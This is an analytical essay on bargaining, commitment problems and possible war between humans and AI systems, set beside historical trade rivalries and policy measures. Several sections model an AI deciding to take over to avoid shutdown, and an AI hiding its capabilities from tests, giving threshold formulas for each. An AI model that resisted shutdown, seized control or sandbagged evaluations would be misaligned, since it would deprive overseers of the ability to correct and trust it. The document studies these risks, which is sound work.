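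A slower shift in power makes it much easier to avoid a fight. Suppose the humans' chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.2 in equal steps over six years, and the AI systems hand over all the income during those years and 0.36 a year afterwards. This deal is worth 0.66 to the humans, slightly more than fighting. If the same fall takes five years, the deal is worth 0.62 and the humans fight. The AI systems would accept six years without income because fighting earlier would get them less.

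AI systems that handed over their whole income would also have nothing to reinvest, so they would grow more slowly, which would reduce the problem. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows that in a model where both sides have full information, shifts in power never cause war if they can negotiate over what makes them powerful. Countries do this when they create demilitarised zones or give up weapons programmes. An AI population could similarly accept a limit on its data centres, or let humans own half of every new one.

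### Would AI systems resist without ambition?

AI systems that expected a crackdown could slow their growth, share their profits, hide their strength, arm themselves or strike first. Slowing down and sharing are compatible with a trade-only strategy. Hiding strength by lying to a tax office or a safety inspector is fraud, and a first strike is a takeover attempt or something close to it. A system that sticks to trade therefore has to accept a lawful shutdown if its concessions fail.

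None of these responses requires ambition, but an AI system needs some reason to resist, such as a wish to keep running or to finish a task. A system that doesn't mind being turned off has no reason to hide or fight, however fast its owner expands it.

A model of this choice appears in Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. An AI gets a constant reward at each step for as long as it runs, so it has no wish to grow. At each step, humans shut it down for good with probability p. It can instead take over, which costs it C but removes the risk of shutdown. If γ is the value it places on a reward one step later relative to the same reward now, it takes over when C is less than

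γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ at 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, the AI takes over if doing so means giving up less than about 49 steps' worth of reward. A less patient AI, with γ at 0.9, would give up only about 4 steps' worth, even if the risk of shutdown were 10%. The AI is dangerous only because it expects humans to switch it off. If they never do, the formula gives −1, so the AI leaves them alone even if a takeover would lose it no reward.

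The model can also be adapted to an AI that only wants to finish a job and doesn't discount the future. At a 1% risk of shutdown, an AI with a 10-step job has no reason to take over, because the takeover would use up a step. With a 100-step job, it would accept a cost of up to about 36 to take over.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which is a strong assumption for a human-level system. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, the patient AI facing a 1% risk of shutdown would need a more than 51% chance of success to justify trying, even if the attempt had no other downside. If humans cut that risk to 0.1%, it would need more than 92%. Governments can therefore discourage an attack by being hard to overthrow and by being slow to shut down systems that behave well.

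He also argues that no stable peace exists if the AI loses nothing by fighting, because humans who know this will shut it down first. The proof is informal and treats the risk of shutdown as fixed, although humans decide whether to shut the AI down. The same humans and AI could therefore end up in conflict or at peace. If the humans become nervous, the risk of shutdown rises and the AI gains more by fighting, which justifies their fear. If they can convince the AI that they won't shut it down, it no longer has a reason to fight and they no longer have a reason to strike first.

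### Halting the honest systems

Mohseni also models when humans would halt an AI before it no longer needed them. Humans and the AI first reach a bargain, and humans then decide whether to let the AI become more capable and independent. If they halt it, both sides keep their current terms; if they don't, they bargain again with a stronger AI. Humans halt the AI whenever they expect the later bargain to give them less than they have now, so they are more willing to halt it the more independence and bargaining power they expect it to gain.

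Halting the AI can leave both sides worse off. If humans have a welfare of 0.8 now and expect the later bargain to leave them with 0.7, they will halt the AI, even if another division would give them 0.9 and also make the AI better off. The AI could avoid this by binding itself now to give humans a set share later, or humans could trust it to care enough about them. Mohseni thinks people should build such a binding arrangement while they still have leverage, but it would have to constrain an AI that might later outthink whoever enforced it.

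In the model, humans can also halt the AI without losing anything they already have. That would no longer be true once they depended on AI for food, as they do in Critch's story.

Humans also need to know how capable the AI is. Suppose people would halt any highly capable AI, but such systems are fairly rare and most tests find nothing alarming. If continuing is worth V to a capable AI and tests detect concealment with probability η, the AI gains by hiding its capability when this costs it less than

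(1 − η) × V

If an AI values continuing to run at 100 and tests catch 30% of the AIs that hide their capabilities, it will accept a loss of up to 70 to hide its own. The same calculation applies to an AI that cares about people, provided it values continuing to run, so concealment doesn't show that a system is hostile. Researchers have already got language models to deliberately underperform on capability tests, but this doesn't show that the models would do so to avoid a shutdown.

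A rule to halt every system above a certain capability would therefore catch those that answered truthfully and miss those that lied. AI systems that strictly followed a trade-only strategy would be among the first halted. Mohseni recommends against basing a decision to halt on capability alone. The decision could also depend on how much of the supply of chips, power and labour still needed people, which inspectors can check without relying on an AI's answers.

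### Disagreeing about who would win

Commitment problems can cause war even between sides that understand each other perfectly, and Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to understand each other badly. Scores on multiple-choice tests are weak evidence of who would win a war, and there has been no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from. Humans may also be overconfident, because many assume that AI will always be docile.

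In the earlier example, if both sides agree that humans have an 80% chance of winning, humans value a war at 0.64 and the AI systems value it at 0.16. That leaves 0.2 of the total income of 1 to bargain over. But if the AI systems believe they have a 50% chance, they value a war at 0.4, while humans still value it at 0.64. These values add up to 1.04, so no division of the income satisfies both sides, even if the balance of power never changes.

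Some compromises would also themselves shift power. For example, accepting an off-switch would weaken AI systems' position in every later negotiation, while being allowed a little self-improvement would make them a little stronger. This weakens Chadefaux's remedy, since each side has to worry that a concession will put it at a disadvantage the next time they bargain.

A war between humans and AI systems might be hard to limit. Countries often spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose, but AI systems may have no civilians or territory, and their data centres may be in human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a physical territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have borders to respect. More practically, he proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, measuring them better, and increasing trade, which gives the rising side less reason to demand new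 terms.

His conclusion that war is relatively likely applies only to AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. A system that keeps traffic moving and wants nothing more doesn't fit that description. But people could not easily tell such a system from one with conflicting goals that was waiting until it was stronger.

### What happened to earlier trading partners

The United States overtook Britain's economy in the 1870s, and by 1913 its output was more than twice as large. Britain didn't fight to prevent this. It accepted arbitration when the Americans intervened in a dispute over Venezuela's border in the 1890s, and in 1901 it gave up its treaty right to a say over a canal in Central America. British investors had invested heavily in American railways, and the British government was more worried about Germany.

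The American economy also overtook Britain's slowly, taking about 40 years to go from the same size to twice as large. An AI sector growing by 20% a year beside a human economy growing by 3% would do the same in four and a half years. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts between countries exceedingly rare. That is reassuring about ordinary trade, but it also means that history has few examples of how countries respond to growth this fast.

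Japan's growth in the 1980s provoked more resistance. Under American pressure, Japan agreed in 1981 to limit its car exports to the United States, and in 1986 it signed an agreement on computer chips. The following year President Reagan imposed tariffs of 100% on about $300 million of Japanese goods, saying that Japan had not kept to the chip agreement. American politicians wanted to protect jobs and important industries. Japanese carmakers responded by building more factories in the United States, which gave American workers and towns a stake in their success.

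AI companies could do something similar by sharing ownership or paying for local services. But Japan had strong reasons to accept the restrictions, because it relied on the United States for its defence and sold a large part of its exports there. AI systems would have comparable reasons only while they depended heavily on others.

In 1941, by contrast, Japan was fighting a war of conquest in China, and in July its troops moved into southern Indochina. The United States responded by freezing Japanese assets, which in practice cut Japan off from the American companies that sold it most of its oil. Japan's leaders could see their reserves running down, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor. The United States was reacting to conquest rather than to successful exports, so the episode is poor evidence that lawful growth leads to war. It is better evidence that embargoes can, because a party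 that expects to be weaker next year has a reason to fight now.

The political scientist Dale Copeland built a theory around such expectations. As Monteiro and Debs summarise it, trade supports peace only when countries don't fear that their partners will cut them off. They object that the theory doesn't explain where those expectations come from, which makes it hard to apply. Even so, it suggests that threatening AI systems with a shutdown encourages good behaviour only if the systems also believe that good behaviour will keep them running.

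Like a trade-only AI population, wealthy trading minorities live under someone else's government and have no army, so they are a closer comparison than rising countries. In 1972 Idi Amin gave most of Uganda's Asian minority 90 days to leave. His government seized their shops and factories and gave many to its supporters, and the economy suffered badly. Amin had little reason to fear that the minority would take over the country, but many Ugandans resented its wealth, and he could seize its property at little risk to himself.

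So a government can turn on a rich trading partner even when it doesn't fear being weaker in the future. Goldstein warns that leaders might similarly use AI as a scapegoat for lost jobs. If powerful companies owned the AI systems and voters held shares in those companies, the systems would have protection that Uganda's Asians lacked. AI systems that owned themselves would have fewer defenders.

Malaysia took a milder course. After deadly riots in 1969, its government set out to raise the share of company stock owned by Malays and other indigenous groups. The goal was to go from about 2% to 30% within two decades, mainly by giving these groups a larger part of new growth. The country's Chinese minority kept most of its businesses and continued to grow richer. Many people unfairly lost university places or contracts because of their ethnicity, but the government changed who owned a growing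 economy without expelling the people who had built much of it.

These cases are too few to calculate the odds of war. But the governments had many choices short of war, and the milder ones worked best when the stronger side could demand a share of the growth and the other side could afford to give it.

### When the AI systems belong to a rival country

Most AI systems would probably work for companies in a few countries. Those countries' governments could tax the companies' profits and might want them to grow faster. Other governments would get much less of the income and might worry about what their rivals could do with it, even if they did not fear the AI systems themselves.

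In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each country holds back because it expects the others to disable its project if it doesn't. The attacks could escalate from spying and secret tampering to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and finally to missile strikes on data centres. The authors think such attacks are already possible, because data centres above ground have no good defence against hypersonic missiles and would take years to bury.

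They point to preventive action from the nuclear age. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the Stuxnet computer worm sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. Goldstein adds Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor. States do sometimes attack a programme before it produces a weapon, but the United States never carried out its plans against China. A nuclear programme is also a much clearer target than a country's growing number of AI systems doing jobs such as accounting.

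Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to separate dangerous projects from everyday AI services, so that rivals leave the everyday services alone. They recommend inspections for this purpose, and they also recommend putting data centres far from cities. But the same chips can be used for accounting one day and weapons research the next. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect a country's supply of AI chips to become a basis of its economic power. A trade-only AI economy could therefore alarm a rival even if it contained nothing that an inspector would classify as a weapons project.

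*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that AI would provide a decisive military advantage only if it brought a very sudden leap in capability. If AI spread through economies gradually, as industrial technology did, other countries could probably keep up well enough to defend themselves. By that reasoning, a secret project to build superintelligence is much more likely to provoke an attack than an AI sector that grows through sales.

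Katzke and Futerman describe a race for superintelligence as a trust dilemma. Each country would prefer that nobody raced, and races only because it thinks the others will. An agreement with reliable inspections could therefore satisfy every country. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections partly because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI. Countries trying to limit an ordinary AI economy would not have that advantage.

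### Can the stronger side tie its own hands?

A country that expects to become much stronger could try to convince others that it won't abuse its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could do this if it developed powerful AI first. It notes that researchers disagree enormously about how likely a preventive war would be, and that Hendrycks and colleagues are among those who rate it most likely. The paper's proposals are about countries, but AI systems that wanted to reassure humans would face much the same obstacles.

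A country's public promise not to dominate others may not reassure its rivals, because a country with overwhelming power may no longer need a good reputation. Expensive gestures don't prove much either, because a country that secretly planned to dominate the others would gain even more than a sincere one from keeping them calm, so it would pay for the same gestures. Rivals also have to worry that sincere leaders will lose office or change their minds.

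Patell and Guest think escrow is more promising. A country would deposit assets, which it would lose if it broke its word and get back if it kept it. In the earlier example, humans need 0.6 of the income in every later year for peace to be worth as much to them as fighting now. That leaves 0.4 for the AI systems, which could expect 0.64 by fighting. To deter them, the deposit would have to be worth at least the difference of 0.24 a year, which comes to 2.4 years of the whole economy's income. It would also have to grow with the economy and be held somewhere the AI systems couldn't seize it.

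Another option is to make an attack impossible by building AI systems that refuse to help with one. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. Rivals would also need to verify that there were no secret systems, and that the known ones would never help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest consider it very hard to reassure a rival who is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. In practice, governments would be unsure whether such power was possible, how long it would last and whether anyone would abuse it, so a combination of weaker measures might be enough to stop them from attacking.

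### What governments have done so far

Governments have already restricted the growth of AI, mostly for reasons that have little to do with how powerful it might become. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 until 2022 because of the land and energy they used. Ireland has in effect blocked most new data centre connections around Dublin since 2021 to protect its electricity grid. Data centres used about a fifth of the country's metered electricity in 2023, more than all its urban homes.

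Texas passed a law in 2025 requiring large new data centres to be able to cut their power use during grid emergencies. Legislators wanted to prevent blackouts, but the law also lets officials put households ahead of computers when electricity runs short, even if the computers might earn more from it. Smith hoped governments would provide this kind of protection when he wrote about people and AI competing for energy.

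The US limits on chip exports to China, which began in October 2022 and have changed several times since, come closer to preventive action. The US government tried to slow China's growth in computing because of what China might do with it later, and said it wanted to stop China from using advanced chips to modernise its armed forces. The controls also gave China a reason to depend less on American suppliers, and it responded by investing more in its own chip industry.

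Utah has gone furthest towards preventing AI systems from owning property. A 2024 law forbids its government bodies to recognise AI as a legal person, though the ban also covers lakes, plants and animals. The law would stop an AI system from holding property in its own name in the state, but not from managing a company's property.
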